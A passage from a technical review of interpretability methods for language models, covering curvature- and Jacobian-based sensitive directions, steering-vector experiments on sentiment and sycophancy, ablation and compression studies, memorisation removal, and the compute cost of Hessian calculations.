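They also subtracted the sharp part from the CAA vector, which left it nearly parallel to the original (cosine above 0.974). They then had the models write passages of 80–150 tokens and scored the passages with automatic classifiers. The cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25 conditions. At layer 13 of Mistral, it raised the sentiment score, which runs from −1 to 1, from 0.67 to 0.97. The gains on sycophancy were smaller, ranging from 0.011 to 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1 in a rerun with 200 passages per condition.

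For sentiment at layer 21 of Qwen, Azizi and colleagues found that the 15 sharp directions overlapped little with the 15 directions of highest variance, which were the top principal components of activations on Wikipedia text. The mean cosine of the angles between the two subspaces, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, was 0.077. Two random subspaces of this size would average about 0.055. This fits Quemy's finding that the directions of high variance and high sensitivity differ in GPT-2 small, but the comparison covers only one of the 36 conditions.

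### How well the evidence supports calling them noise

Azizi and colleagues attribute their results to how later layers amplify changes. A small push along a sharp direction causes large changes in the logits, which they argue vary erratically between inputs. The effects of a push along a flat direction should be smaller but more consistent.

The failure rates of 53–100% are weak evidence for this because they don't account for what the model would have done without steering. Suppose the unsteered model gives the target a probability of 10% and the anti-target 30%, and a push changes these to 15% and 25%. The push has helped, but it counts as a failure because the anti-target is still more likely. Vectors built from random directions failed on 60–86% of inputs in most conditions. The sharp part failed on more than 86% in only 17 of the 36 conditions. These included five of the nine for sycophancy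 but one of the nine for sentiment, so on sentiment it may have been no worse than a random vector.

The highest failure rates don't look like noise either. For sycophancy at two of the three Llama layers, the sharp part failed on every input, whereas erratic effects should have produced some successes. Either the push consistently favoured the anti-target, in which case reversing it might have helped, or the unsteered model already preferred the anti-target on every input.

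The written passages are better evidence, because Azizi and colleagues could compare them with passages from the unsteered model. The sharp part moved sentiment the wrong way in all nine conditions, and in the larger rerun it reduced honesty in all ten sycophancy conditions. However, restoring the sharp part to full length made it 4.5 to 10 times as long as it was in the CAA vector. A push this strong could disrupt the model even if the sharp part did little harm at its original length.

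Removing the sharp part avoids this problem, but the original vectors were often poor baselines. For sycophancy, the CAA vector pointed the wrong way in all three models, so a vector could score better just by having less effect. At layer 14 of Llama, the best cleaned vector scored 0.765 on honesty, the same as the unsteered model. Removing 25 directions instead of five lowered the score to 0.698, below the original vector's.

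Two results are harder to explain this way. On sycophancy, the cleaned vector beat a reversed CAA vector in eight of ten conditions, so the original vector's problem was not just its sign. On sentiment, the cleaned vector strengthened the intended effect by making the text more positive, so the sharp part probably did interfere there. Removing an equally large part of the vector along directions of ordinary curvature would show whether the curvature was the reason.

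The evidence about flat directions is less secure. Forty Lanczos steps give 40 approximate eigenvectors in a space of about 4,000 dimensions, so the "flat" directions are only the 15 flattest of those 40. When Azizi and colleagues increased the number of steps from 20 to 80 in one condition, the eigenvalue ratio rose from 766 to 1,488 because the extra steps produced smaller eigenvalues. The sharp part's share of the squared length was much more stable, at 4.61% with 40 steps and 4.78% with 60 and 80.

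Steering with the flat part alone had no failures in 1,000 evaluations for sentiment at layer 21 of Qwen. But at the best layer of each of the other two models, it failed on about half the sentiment inputs, and for sycophancy its failure rates at the best layers were 25–59%. Low curvature is therefore not enough to make a steering vector reliable.

A flat direction can also have a large effect on the target. At layer 19 of Mistral, the target's probability minus the anti-target's was −0.028 with the CAA vector and +0.317 with its flat part. This can happen because the curvature of the loss depends on the token probabilities as well as on how much the direction changes the logits. If there are two possible tokens and the target has a probability of 1%, the slope of the loss with respect to the target's logit is −0.99, while the curvature is only 0.0099. A direction can therefore be flat even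 though it raises the logit of an unlikely target, which is the aim of steering.

The choice of target token may matter less than it seems to, because the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian doesn't depend on it. When Azizi and colleagues built the loss from six to eight tokens on each side, the new sharp subspace had a mean cosine of 0.61 with the old one, far above chance but well below 1. A more important limit is that the loss covers only the first token of the reply, so a direction that mainly affects later tokens could look flat. Azizi and colleagues also computed the curvature at a strength of 1 but generated the sentiment and sycophancy passages at a strength of 3, where the local approximation may no longer hold.

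### How a relevant direction can fail at steering

Steering adds the same vector to every input, so it relies on directions whose effects are consistent across inputs. GPT-2 small has a direction that represents which of two names to avoid. The model uses this direction and people can describe it, but its effects are inconsistent, so someone who judged directions only by whether they steer the model reliably would call it noise.

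A sensitivity matrix would still rank such a direction highly if its effects were large, because the matrix includes effects that vary with the input (the centred part) as well as consistent ones (the mean part). Sharp directions can therefore matter to the model's predictions even if only the mean part is useful for steering. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a similar distinction to justify averaging Jacobians over a thousand prompts. A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to put a concept into words and how that prompt uses the concept, and averaging isolates the general tendency.

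Azizi and colleagues suggest that the sharp directions capture surface features, such as wording and response format, but they don't test whether these features predict which way a push changes the output. If this is right, the directions would get in the way of controlling sentiment, but people could still describe what they represent.

### Sensitive directions and plateaus in GPT-2

Another group of experiments tests whether a model responds more strongly to pushes along its own features than to others. In superposition, features share dimensions and interfere slightly with each other, so Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) predicted in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions* that training should make a network insensitive to small disturbances. A push spread thinly over many features should then have little effect, while a push of the same size concentrated on a few should have more.

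One set of experiments changed the activation at the last token of short texts, early in GPT-2 small, and measured the KL divergence from the original prediction. Rotating a real activation in a random direction barely changed the prediction until the angle reached about 40 degrees. This region of low response is called a plateau. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones had no plateau. The prediction also changed sooner when a real activation was moved towards another real one than when it was moved towards an artificial one, which suggested that the directions between real activations are special.

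A better comparison removed most of that second effect. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) note that moving towards another activation also removes the original, so that halfway there, half of it is gone. They instead pushed along the difference between two unrelated activations, which leaves the original in place. Across about 2 million tokens at layer 6, pushing along differences between real activations had nearly the same effect as pushing along differences between artificial ones. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in its result on sensitive directions.

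Random directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations changed the output more than random directions drawn uniformly. Researchers had been puzzled that the errors of sparse autoencoders changed GPT-2's output much more than uniform random pushes of the same length. Most of that gap disappeared when the errors were compared with covariance-matched pushes, although the result varied by layer. A direction that changes the output more than a uniform random one may therefore just be more typical of how activations vary. However, Quemy found that the directions of highest variance in GPT-2 small's final activations had less effect than random ones, so the right comparison may depend on the layer.

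Lee and Heimersheim also tested directions from sparse autoencoders, choosing ones that were inactive in the text. Directions from every type of autoencoder they tested had more effect than uniform random directions, but only some types had more effect than covariance-matched random directions. Autoencoders with fewer active directions per token gave directions with larger effects. The end-to-end autoencoders of Braun and colleagues didn't give stronger directions than ordinary ones, even though they are trained to preserve the model's output. At about 30 active directions per token, those trained only on the output gave the weakest directions. Lee and Heimersheim suspect this is because these autoencoders' directions are spread more evenly through the space.

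The evidence for the plateaus themselves is stronger. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports large regions of activation space within which the output barely changes. In OLMo-7B, the boundaries between these regions became sharper during training, and dissimilar prompts occupied different regions. However, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that activations assembled from sparse autoencoder directions lack the plateaus found around real activations, even when their statistics are made more realistic. A list of features therefore seems to leave out part of what makes an activation normal for the model. Plateaus don't prove superposition, because any model that gives stable predictions for similar texts could have them.

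The forum post *Activation plateaus*, based on work from a 2025 fellowship, examines where such plateaus come from in GPT-2 Large. The experiments moved gradually between activations from two texts that differed only in the last word. For some pairs, the output hardly changed at first, then switched quickly to the other text's output and stayed there. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed these plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The MLP layers' Jacobians were largest where the output switched.

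The gradient at a real activation can be small along a direction that matters, as it can when the model makes a confident prediction. Inside a plateau, the gradient could be small along a direction that leads to a nearby boundary, so researchers also need to measure the effects of larger steps.

### Steering with singular vectors of the Jacobian

The right singular vectors of the Jacobian from one layer's activations to a later layer's are the eigenvectors of $J^{\top}J$, ordered by how strongly a small push along each changes the later activations. Ayyub and Strand (2026) compute them between distant layers and use them as steering vectors in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*. On seven behavioural evaluations of Qwen3-14B, these vectors steered the model more strongly than CAA vectors. They did nearly as well as vectors from a more compute-intensive method,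 which searches for the push that most changes a later layer's activations and doesn't assume that the effect is linear.

The accompanying forum post, *Power Steering*, gives the clearest example. Qwen3-1.7B-Base received arithmetic problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" after examples that gave only the final answer. It also gave only a final answer, which was right about 6% of the time. Adding one singular vector of the Jacobian from layer 7 to layer 25 made it work through the steps and raised its accuracy to 90%.

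The vector also raised accuracy on related problems, from 0% to 71% on two-digit addition and from 6% to 85% on problems with three variables, but lowered it from 79% to 68% on hard word problems. The base model could already do the multiplication when asked directly, so the vector seems to change how the model approaches the problem rather than give it a new skill.

Some evidence suggests that this direction also has a meaning in the unsteered model. On arithmetic prompts, the MLP output's component along it was 3.7 times as large as along random directions, compared with 0.6 times on word problems unrelated to maths. But a second direction that also produced step-by-step answers was most active on the prompts unrelated to maths. The post suggests that this second direction represents answering questions in general.

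The post's search covered 378 pairs of layers. Sensitivity alone would not have identified the useful direction, because a singular vector ranked above it for the same pair of layers didn't have the same benefit. On stories and code, most vectors changed only style or formatting. A large KL divergence was a poor indicator of changed behaviour, because it sometimes came from one odd token at the start of an otherwise normal reply.

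This selection also helps explain why these vectors steered well while Azizi and colleagues' sharp directions didn't. In the post's comparison with CAA on Qwen3-14B, the researcher computed 12 vectors per method, kept the ones with the largest and most regular effects on the desired answer, and tried both signs. Azizi and colleagues fixed the combination of sharp directions and its sign in advance. A set of sensitive directions can contain a few good steering vectors even if an arbitrary combination of them steers badly.

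*Deep causal transcoding*, a forum post from 2024, explains why singular vectors may fail to separate a model's features. It models how pushing the activations at one layer changes them ten or more layers later, treating the effect as a sum of simple parts, each with one input direction and one output direction. When the effect is linear, singular vectors are guaranteed to recover these parts only if the input directions are all at right angles to each other and the output directions are too. This limits the number of parts to the number of dimensions in the residual stream, which rules out superposition. Versions of the method that also use higher derivatives can separate directions that aren't at right angles, and the version based only on singular vectors gave the weakest results.

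Averaging the Jacobians before looking for directions may help, because consistent effects then count for more. *An exploration of the J-lens*, an unfinished forum post from 2026, did this for Gemma-4-31B. Steering along the few directions that at first seemed to dominate did very little, because the post had measured effects by the size of the change in the final activation, and Gemma's last normalisation step shrinks some coordinates about 30 times more than others. Measuring the size of the change in the logits instead caused a different problem in the early layers, where the top directions mostly raised the scores of a huge number of tokens that the model almost never produces. The post finally ranked directions by the average square root of the KL divergence, which gives such tokens little weight.

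The two strongest directions at layer 30 had recognisable effects, but neither had a single clear meaning. Pushing activations one way along the first produced British spellings and more personal, old-fashioned prose, while pushing them the other way produced corporate language. When the prompt was a history of an English village, the model wrote about a manor and its lord with one push, and about new businesses and economic growth with the opposite push. The second direction ran from childlike or casual speech to academic and legal writing. With a strong push towards the childlike end, the model wrote a tenancy agreement that forbade pets "no matter how cute they are".

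## Experiments that delete directions ranked by sensitivity

Steering adds to a model's activations, but researchers can also delete a direction from them and measure how much worse the predictions get. This tests whether the model depends on the values its activations normally have along that direction. Deleting directions that rank as sensitive doesn't always make predictions much worse. In several newer models, deleting 128 of them barely changed the predictions, although many of those directions may not have been sensitive on new text. Studies that compress or edit models give sensitivity rankings more support.

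### What a deletion measures

Researchers first rank directions by variance, by sensitivity or by a combination of the two. They put the $k$ directions they want to delete into a matrix $U$, as columns at right angles with length 1, so that $P = UU^{\top}$ picks out the part of an activation that lies along them. They then replace $h$ with

$$h - P(h - \bar h),$$

which gives every token the average value along the deleted directions, and run the later layers as usual. Some researchers set the values to zero instead, or do the reverse and keep only $Ph$. The result is a rise in loss, a KL divergence from the original prediction or a drop in a test score.

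For a single direction $v$, the Fisher approximation predicts an average cost of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v^{\top}(h-\bar h))^2\big]\; v^{\top}Fv ,$$

provided that the sensitivity doesn't depend on the activation. The first factor after the ½ is the variance along $v$ and the second is the sensitivity, so a deletion measures their product. In the three-direction example used to explain the interaction basis, deleting the direction of highest variance changes the output by 1 on average (in squared length), deleting the most sensitive one changes it by 0.5, and deleting the one with the largest product changes it by 4. The most sensitive direction is the cheapest to delete because the activations hardly vary along it.

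The approximation can also fail because deleting a direction may change the activations a lot. For example, it could greatly underestimate the effect of deleting a direction that encodes an open bracket.

### Sensitive directions that a model can lose

Bell studied whether random noise can hide a user's text when somebody stores a model's activations. As part of that work, Bell ranked directions halfway through nine models by gradient covariance, then either deleted the top 128, by setting the activations along them to zero, or kept only those 128. The table gives the median KL divergence, in nats, from the original prediction for six of the models.

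| Model | Dimensions | Top 128 deleted | Only top 128 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 5.85 | 2.97 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 7.01 | 4.26 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,048 | 0.006 | 3.05 |
| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 0.023 | 1.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 5.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 0.201 | 10.54 |

Deleting the 128 directions did little harm to the newer models but badly damaged the GPT-2 models, partly because 128 directions are 17% of the dimensions in GPT-2 small and only 3% in Mistral-7B. When Bell used 32 directions in GPT-2 small, or 4%, deleting them raised the loss by 2.28 nats and keeping only them raised it by 5.18. Deletion was also the less harmful of the two in Mistral, but the increase from deletion in GPT-2 small was still 35 times larger than Mistral's. Setting values to zero may also do extra damage in GPT-2, which depends on a few coordinates with huge, nearly constant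 values. Bell suggests that architecture and training matter too, but these models differ in too many ways to single out a cause.

In GPT-2 small, the sensitive directions carry more information than the same number of random ones. Keeping 128 random directions degraded the output by 6.34 nats, over twice as much as keeping the 128 most sensitive. This comparison doesn't include principal components, so it doesn't show whether ranking by variance would have worked better. Salfati's experiment on GPT-2 suggests that it might. Keeping the 256 directions of highest variance in six blocks raised the loss by about 1.1 nats, whereas keeping the 256 most sensitive directions in a single layer degraded the output by 2.23 nats in Bell's test. The comparison is rough because the texts, layers and measures were different.

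Bell also swapped parts of the activations between 25 pairs of unrelated texts in Mistral-7B. Replacing one text's values along the 128 directions with the other's left the top prediction unchanged in 96% of pairs. Replacing the rest of the activations instead moved the prediction most of the way to the other text's, with a median KL divergence of 0.59 nats from the other text's prediction and 5.91 from the original. Bell concludes that we can't use sensitivity to find where a model stores the information it uses to predict.

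This may be true, but the Mistral experiment is weak evidence for it, because most of the 128 directions were not the sensitive ones on new text. When Bell computed them from one set of 200 samples, they accounted for 99% of the gradient covariance in that set but only 6.7% in a second set. On average, 128 random directions out of 4,096 would account for 3.1%. The corresponding figures for the two 14-billion-parameter models were 5.3% and 6.2%, against 2.5% for random directions.

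One of Bell's noise experiments also suggests that much of the sensitivity lies outside the 128 directions. Adding a small amount of noise to all of Mistral's directions worsened its predictions by 0.119 nats, and leaving the 128 directions free of noise reduced this only to 0.114. If those directions had held nearly all the sensitivity, protecting them should have removed nearly all of the effect. The swap also exchanged 3% of the dimensions in one case and 97% in the other, so a random set of 128 directions might have given much the same result.

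Instability is a less convincing explanation for TinyLlama and Phi-2, where Bell used ten times as many samples and deletion did even less harm. Bell reports the stability test only for the three largest models, so we don't know how reliable the directions were in the smaller ones. Another possibility is that the directions really were sensitive but the activations hardly varied along them, so deleting them would do little harm.

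### Choosing what to keep when compressing a model

Compression gives researchers a practical reason to rank directions. One common method saves memory by keeping only the directions of highest variance in the activations that enter each layer. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, propose a method that also uses gradients, called Fisher-Aligned Subspace Compression (FASC). Its stated aim is to choose the projection $P$ that minimises

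$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g^{\top}(x - Px))^2\big],$$

where $x$ is the activation and $g$ is the gradient of the loss. This is the average squared change in the loss, to first order, from discarding the rest of $x$. It pairs each activation with its own gradient, so in principle it avoids the interaction basis's problem with rare features.

However, the formula they use to find the directions doesn't follow from this aim. It scores directions using the covariance between activations and gradients, so every direction scores zero if the two are uncorrelated. Suppose the activation and the gradient along some direction are each +1 or −1, independently of each other. Discarding the direction changes the loss by about 1 every time, but its score is zero. The experiments therefore test the formula rather than the aim.

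The table shows the results for Mistral-7B after each method discarded half the directions. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, LAMA tests whether the model can fill in missing facts, BBH tests reasoning, and BLiMP tests whether the model can tell which of two sentences is grammatical. The gradient-weighted method multiplies each coordinate of the activation by its gradient, then finds the directions of highest variance.

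| Method | MMLU | LAMA | BBH | BLiMP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 62.3 | 54.1 | 49.8 | 84.5 | 5.24 |
| Variance only | 51.5 | 42.8 | 41.2 | 82.3 | 6.12 |
| Gradient-weighted | 54.8 | 46.5 | 42.8 | 82.8 | 5.88 |
| FASC | 57.8 | 50.4 | 45.5 | 83.1 | 5.65 |

Using gradients helped on every measure, and FASC helped most. The advantage shrinks when fewer directions are deleted. With 80% kept, FASC beat the variance method by only 0.7 points on MMLU.

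Shihab and colleagues infer that high-variance directions encode grammar, while facts are encoded in low-variance directions to which the loss is sensitive. Accuracy on dates of birth and death, for example, fell from 54.2% to 32.1% with the variance method but only to 48.5% with FASC. But the grammar test may be easier for a damaged model to pass, since the model only has to choose between two sentences, while the fact test requires the right word.

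They also found that the chosen subspace changed a lot when they computed it from false statements, and take this as confirmation that it encodes facts. But false statements would probably change the subspace even if it didn't encode facts. A model gives wrong words a low probability, which makes their gradients large, so those words would dominate any average of gradients.

The reported gains are also surprisingly regular, which is a reason to want a replication. With half the directions kept, FASC's advantage on MMLU is exactly 5.6 points in four of the six models. If the results hold up, they support using gradients to decide which half of a model's directions to keep, but we still wouldn't know what any one of the roughly 2,000 remaining directions in Mistral represents.

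### Low curvature and rarely used knowledge

Deleting the lowest-ranked directions can be as informative as deleting the highest-ranked ones. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) deleted the lowest-ranked directions from a model's weights rather than from the residual stream. Their edit therefore stops particular MLP layers from using certain inputs in certain ways, while every other component can still read the same activations.

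They used the two-part approximation to the Hessian from the degeneracy argument, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. If $a_j$ and $b_i$ are the eigenvectors of the activation part and the gradient part for a weight matrix $W$, with eigenvalues $g_j$ and $k_i$, the weights can be written as

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, b_i a_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = b_i^{\top} W a_j .$$

Each term has an estimated curvature proportional to $k_i g_j$. Merullo and colleagues kept the terms with the highest curvature until they had 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. The ranking does not depend on the size of the coefficient $C_{ij}$, although the predicted increase in loss from removing a term is proportional to $C_{ij}^2 k_i g_j$. Removing a term with low curvature and a large coefficient could therefore increase the loss more than removing a higher-ranked term.

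They edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. The edit reduced the share of memorised training passages that the model recited word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of famous quotations, recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

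The effect on other tasks depended on what they required. The table shows how much of its original performance the edited model kept.

| Type of task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It mostly kept its accuracy on common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on the names of company CEOs fell by 78%.

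Memorised text depends on directions of low average curvature, although earlier studies found that the loss is sharply curved around individual memorised examples. Merullo and colleagues explain that each example has its own sharp directions, which contribute little to an average over all the data. They say that these directions largely cancel out, but it would be more accurate to call them diluted, because contributions to the Fisher information can't be negative. For example, a term with a curvature of 1,000 on 0.01% of tokens and zero elsewhere has an average curvature of 0.1, while a term with a curvature of 1 on every token has an average of 1. The two-part approximation can widen the gap, because it tends to underestimate the importance of rare features.

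So a direction can have low average curvature because the model rarely uses it, even if the model sometimes needs it. A search for channels could therefore miss one that carries a single specific fact, since that channel could rank near the bottom when the matrix is averaged over ordinary text.

Curvature may not have been necessary for the main result. Merullo and colleagues also tried removing the smallest singular values of the weight matrices, which requires no gradients. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this worked about as well as the curvature edit, reducing recitation to 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5. The curvature edit did better in a 1-billion-parameter model, where it reduced recitation of the quotations to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the singular-value edit. It also did better in an image classifier that had memorised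 random labels for a tenth of its training images. Both edits removed nearly all the memorised labels, but accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with the curvature edit and only to 67.8% with the singular-value edit.

### Directions that matter only when someone intervenes

An intervention can change a model's output through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with activation patching, which copies part of an activation from the model's run on one text into its run on another.

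Suppose an activation has two coordinates. One is 1 when the model should avoid the first name in a sentence and −1 when it should avoid the second name, but no later layer uses it. The other is always 0, though changing it would affect later layers. The model therefore uses neither coordinate to choose a name. Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of direction disconnected and the second kind dormant.

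The diagonal direction is $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. If we copy the value along $v$ from a sentence of the first type to one of the second, the second sentence's activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The dormant coordinate now has a value it never has in normal use, and the output changes. The change depends on the names in the right way, so $v$ appears to be the direction the model uses to represent them.

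Deletion can mislead in the same way. Removing the part of (1, 0) that lies along $v$ leaves (½, −½), and removing it from (−1, 0) leaves (−½, ½). The deletion changes the dormant coordinate in both cases, which affects the output. If we delete both coordinates instead, the output stays the same. Deleting more directions can therefore do less harm, and harm from deleting one direction doesn't prove that the model was using it.

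Makelov and colleagues found a real example in a task where the model has to work out which of two people received something. They used gradient descent to search for a direction that would change the model's answer when its value was copied from one sentence to another, and found one inside an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere that encodes the same information and passed further tests of how the model uses it, so the method can find real representations too.

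The inside of an MLP layer is especially prone to this illusion. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on what it writes. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to it. Many components read from the stream, and even after the last layer, the final matrix has about 50,000 outputs and can respond to changes in almost any direction. The one guaranteed exception in GPT-2 is the direction that raises every coordinate equally, because the normalisation steps subtract the mean. Other directions may have very weak effects, but there is no obvious threshold below which a direction is irrelevant, so we have to choose how small an effect to ignore.

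Dormant directions are a particular problem for methods based on sensitivity alone. In the example, a sensitivity matrix would rank the dormant coordinate first, although deleting it would change nothing. The interaction basis would drop both coordinates, one because it never varies and the other because it has no effect. If many of the sensitive directions in the newer models are close to dormant, that would explain why Bell could delete them with so little damage. Measuring how much activations vary along those directions, on text not used to choose them, would help test this.

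Deletion can also make a direction look less important than it is. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers disable one component, later components that are normally inactive can take over its function. A model might also store the same information along two directions, in which case deleting either one alone would have little effect.

### Importance without meaningful axes

Even a perfectly reliable deletion experiment couldn't find the meaningful directions within an important subspace. The result depends only on $P$, and if we rotate the directions within the subspace by any rotation matrix $R$, then

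$$(UR)(UR)^{\top} = URR^{\top}U^{\top} = UU^{\top} = P .$$

Deleting the subspace therefore gives the same result whichever basis we choose for it. For example, deleting the 24-dimensional subspace for open brackets in Pythia-1B showed that the model depends on it, but not which directions within it are meaningful.

Deleting directions one at a time doesn't show which of them have simple descriptions. Suppose one axis tracks whether a word is a noun and another tracks whether the text is in French. If the two are uncorrelated, with equal variance and equal sensitivity, and their effects on the output are independent, then deleting either axis is predicted to change the output as much as deleting any mixture of them. The predicted change therefore couldn't be used to tell the two describable axes from the mixtures. A subspace could also be vital to a model without having any axes that people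 can describe.

Deleting a direction gives better evidence of what it represents when researchers predict which abilities the deletion will damage and which it will leave intact. The curvature edit partly meets this standard, since Merullo and colleagues set out to suppress recitation and largely preserved the model's reasoning. But they removed many terms at once, so they learned what the group does but not what any single term represents.

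## What the methods cost on large models

Some methods need thousands of times more computation than others. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one GPU should need only minutes to compute the gradient covariance at every layer, but the local interaction basis (LIB) could take thousands of hours. Even a fast method gives unreliable directions if the text sample is too small.

The estimates below are for a model with 8 billion parameters, a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the same shape as Llama-3.1-8B. They assume 512,000 tokens of text, the amount Bushnaq and colleagues used to compute LIB's Jacobians on GPT-2 small. They also assume an A100 GPU running at 125 trillion operations per second, 40% of its peak. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 16 billion operations per token for this model. A backward pass takes about the same if it computes gradients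 only for activations, not weights.

### Gradient covariance and Fisher information

Computing the gradient covariance takes one forward and one backward pass per batch of text. The backward pass gives a separate gradient $g$ for every token at every layer, and we add $gg^{\top}$ to a running total for that layer. Each total is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which takes up 67 MB in 32-bit numbers, or about 2 GB for all 32 layers. Updating the totals adds about 3% to the computation, since it takes about 1 billion operations per token and the two passes take 32 billion. The whole computation should take a little over two minutes, plus a few seconds per layer to find the eigenvectors.

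A token's activation affects the predictions at all later positions, and a single backward pass adds up the gradients from all of them. Squaring the sum introduces cross-terms between predictions, but these average to zero if the model is well calibrated, so using a single pass is usually reasonable.

Estimating the Fisher information takes the same amount of compute if we draw one label per position from the model's predictions. The cross-terms then average to zero even if the model is badly calibrated. Soen and Sun explain that computing the Fisher information exactly requires the full Jacobian of the outputs, whereas the compute needed for sampling depends on the number of draws, not the number of outputs. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the Jacobian has 128,000 rows, each of which takes a backward pass. Because the logits are a linear function of 4,096 final activations, 4,096 passes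 are enough, but that still takes about 2,000 times as much compute as sampling.

### Hessian-vector products and Lanczos iteration

We can find the main eigenvectors of the Hessian without computing the whole matrix, as long as we can multiply it by any vector $v$ we choose. The result, $Hv$, is a Hessian-vector product, and it measures how the gradient changes when the activation moves along $v$. To get it exactly, we compute the gradient, take its dot product with $v$, and differentiate again. The finite-difference version instead compares the gradients at two nearby points:

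$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(h + \delta v) - \nabla L(h - \delta v)}{2\delta}.$$

For the loss $h^4$ at $h = 1$, the true second derivative is 12, and a step of $\delta = 0.1$ gives 12.04. A smaller step reduces this error but increases the effect of rounding, because the estimate divides the rounding error by a smaller number. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) gives the step sizes that best balance the two errors for Hessians with respect to weights. In 32-bit arithmetic, a step of 0.001 to 0.01 gives errors of around 0.00001. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the best step is around 0.1 and gives errors of around 0.01.

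Rounding can also be a problem for activations. A step of 0.01 along a typical direction in 4,096 dimensions changes each coordinate by about 0.00016. Near a value of 1, bfloat16 can't represent changes much smaller than 0.004, so the step would disappear. Researchers can avoid this by running the later layers in 32-bit arithmetic.

Lanczos iteration turns a series of these products into approximate eigenvectors. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) sets out the steps:

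1. Start with a random unit vector $q_1$.
2. Compute $Hq_1$ and record $\alpha_1 = q_1^{\top}Hq_1$.
3. Subtract the part of $Hq_1$ that lies along $q_1$, and record the length of the remainder as $\beta_1$.
4. Divide the remainder by its length to get $q_2$, and repeat, each time subtracting the parts along all earlier vectors.
5. Put the $\alpha$ values on the diagonal of a small matrix and the $\beta$ values on either side of it. Its eigenvalues approximate some of those of $H$, and its eigenvectors give the combinations of $q_1, q_2, \dots$ that approximate the corresponding eigenvectors.

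Suppose $H$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, and $q_1 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Then $Hq_1 = (9, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, so $\alpha_1 = 5$. The remainder is $(4, -4)/\sqrt{2}$, which has length 4, so $\beta_1 = 4$ and $q_2 = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The next step gives $\alpha_2 = 5$. The small matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 9 and 1, as they should be. In a large space, a few dozen steps usually find the eigenvalues at the extremes of the spectrum well and the rest poorly. The repeated subtraction in step 4 matters because rounding errors otherwise make the vectors drift out of perpendicular, and the method returns false copies of eigenvalues it has already found.

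Azizi and colleagues found the sharp directions for steering in 40 steps, using finite differences and 12 prompts. This took about 40 seconds per layer on one A6000, a workstation GPU, so 32 layers would take about 21 minutes. Computing the full Hessian seems feasible at this speed, although they call it infeasible. At about one second per product, the 4,096 products would take 68 minutes per layer, and the matrix would fit in 67 MB.

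The computation takes little GPU time only because it uses just 12 prompts. With 512,000 tokens, each product in our example requires two forward and two backward passes over all the text. Forty products would take about 3 GPU-hours per layer, or roughly 90 for the whole model. Storing each layer's activations would roughly halve this time, because we would only have to rerun the layers after it.

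Hessians with respect to weights are much harder to handle, because every vector in the calculation has one entry per weight. For our model, 40 such vectors would take 1.3 terabytes in 32-bit numbers, compared with less than 1 MB for activations. According to *HessFormer* (2025), even one Hessian-vector product for a model with 10 to 100 billion parameters needs more memory than a single GPU has. HessFormer splits the work across several GPUs and has been run on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Granziol and Juarev have since analysed models with up to 100 billion parameters. With their method, one product for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took 22 seconds on eight GPUs, about a quarter of HessFormer's time. In two smaller models, the rest of the Lanczos calculation added only 1–2% to the time the products took.

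### Why fused attention gets in the way

Exact Hessian-vector products require differentiating twice, which the fastest attention code often doesn't support. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a simple implementation stores a table with $N^2$ entries per head for a text of $N$ tokens. Fused kernels such as FlashAttention compute the table in small blocks and never store all of it. These kernels have hand-written code for the first derivative but usually none for the second.

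Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) point out in *FlashBoB* that none of the accelerated attention options in PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, can be differentiated twice. Researchers therefore have to use the version that stores the tables. With 12 heads and four texts of 8,192 tokens each, one set of tables takes 13 GB in 32-bit numbers, and the calculation needs several sets. In tests of one attention layer of this size, that version ran out of memory on an 80 GB A100 GPU.

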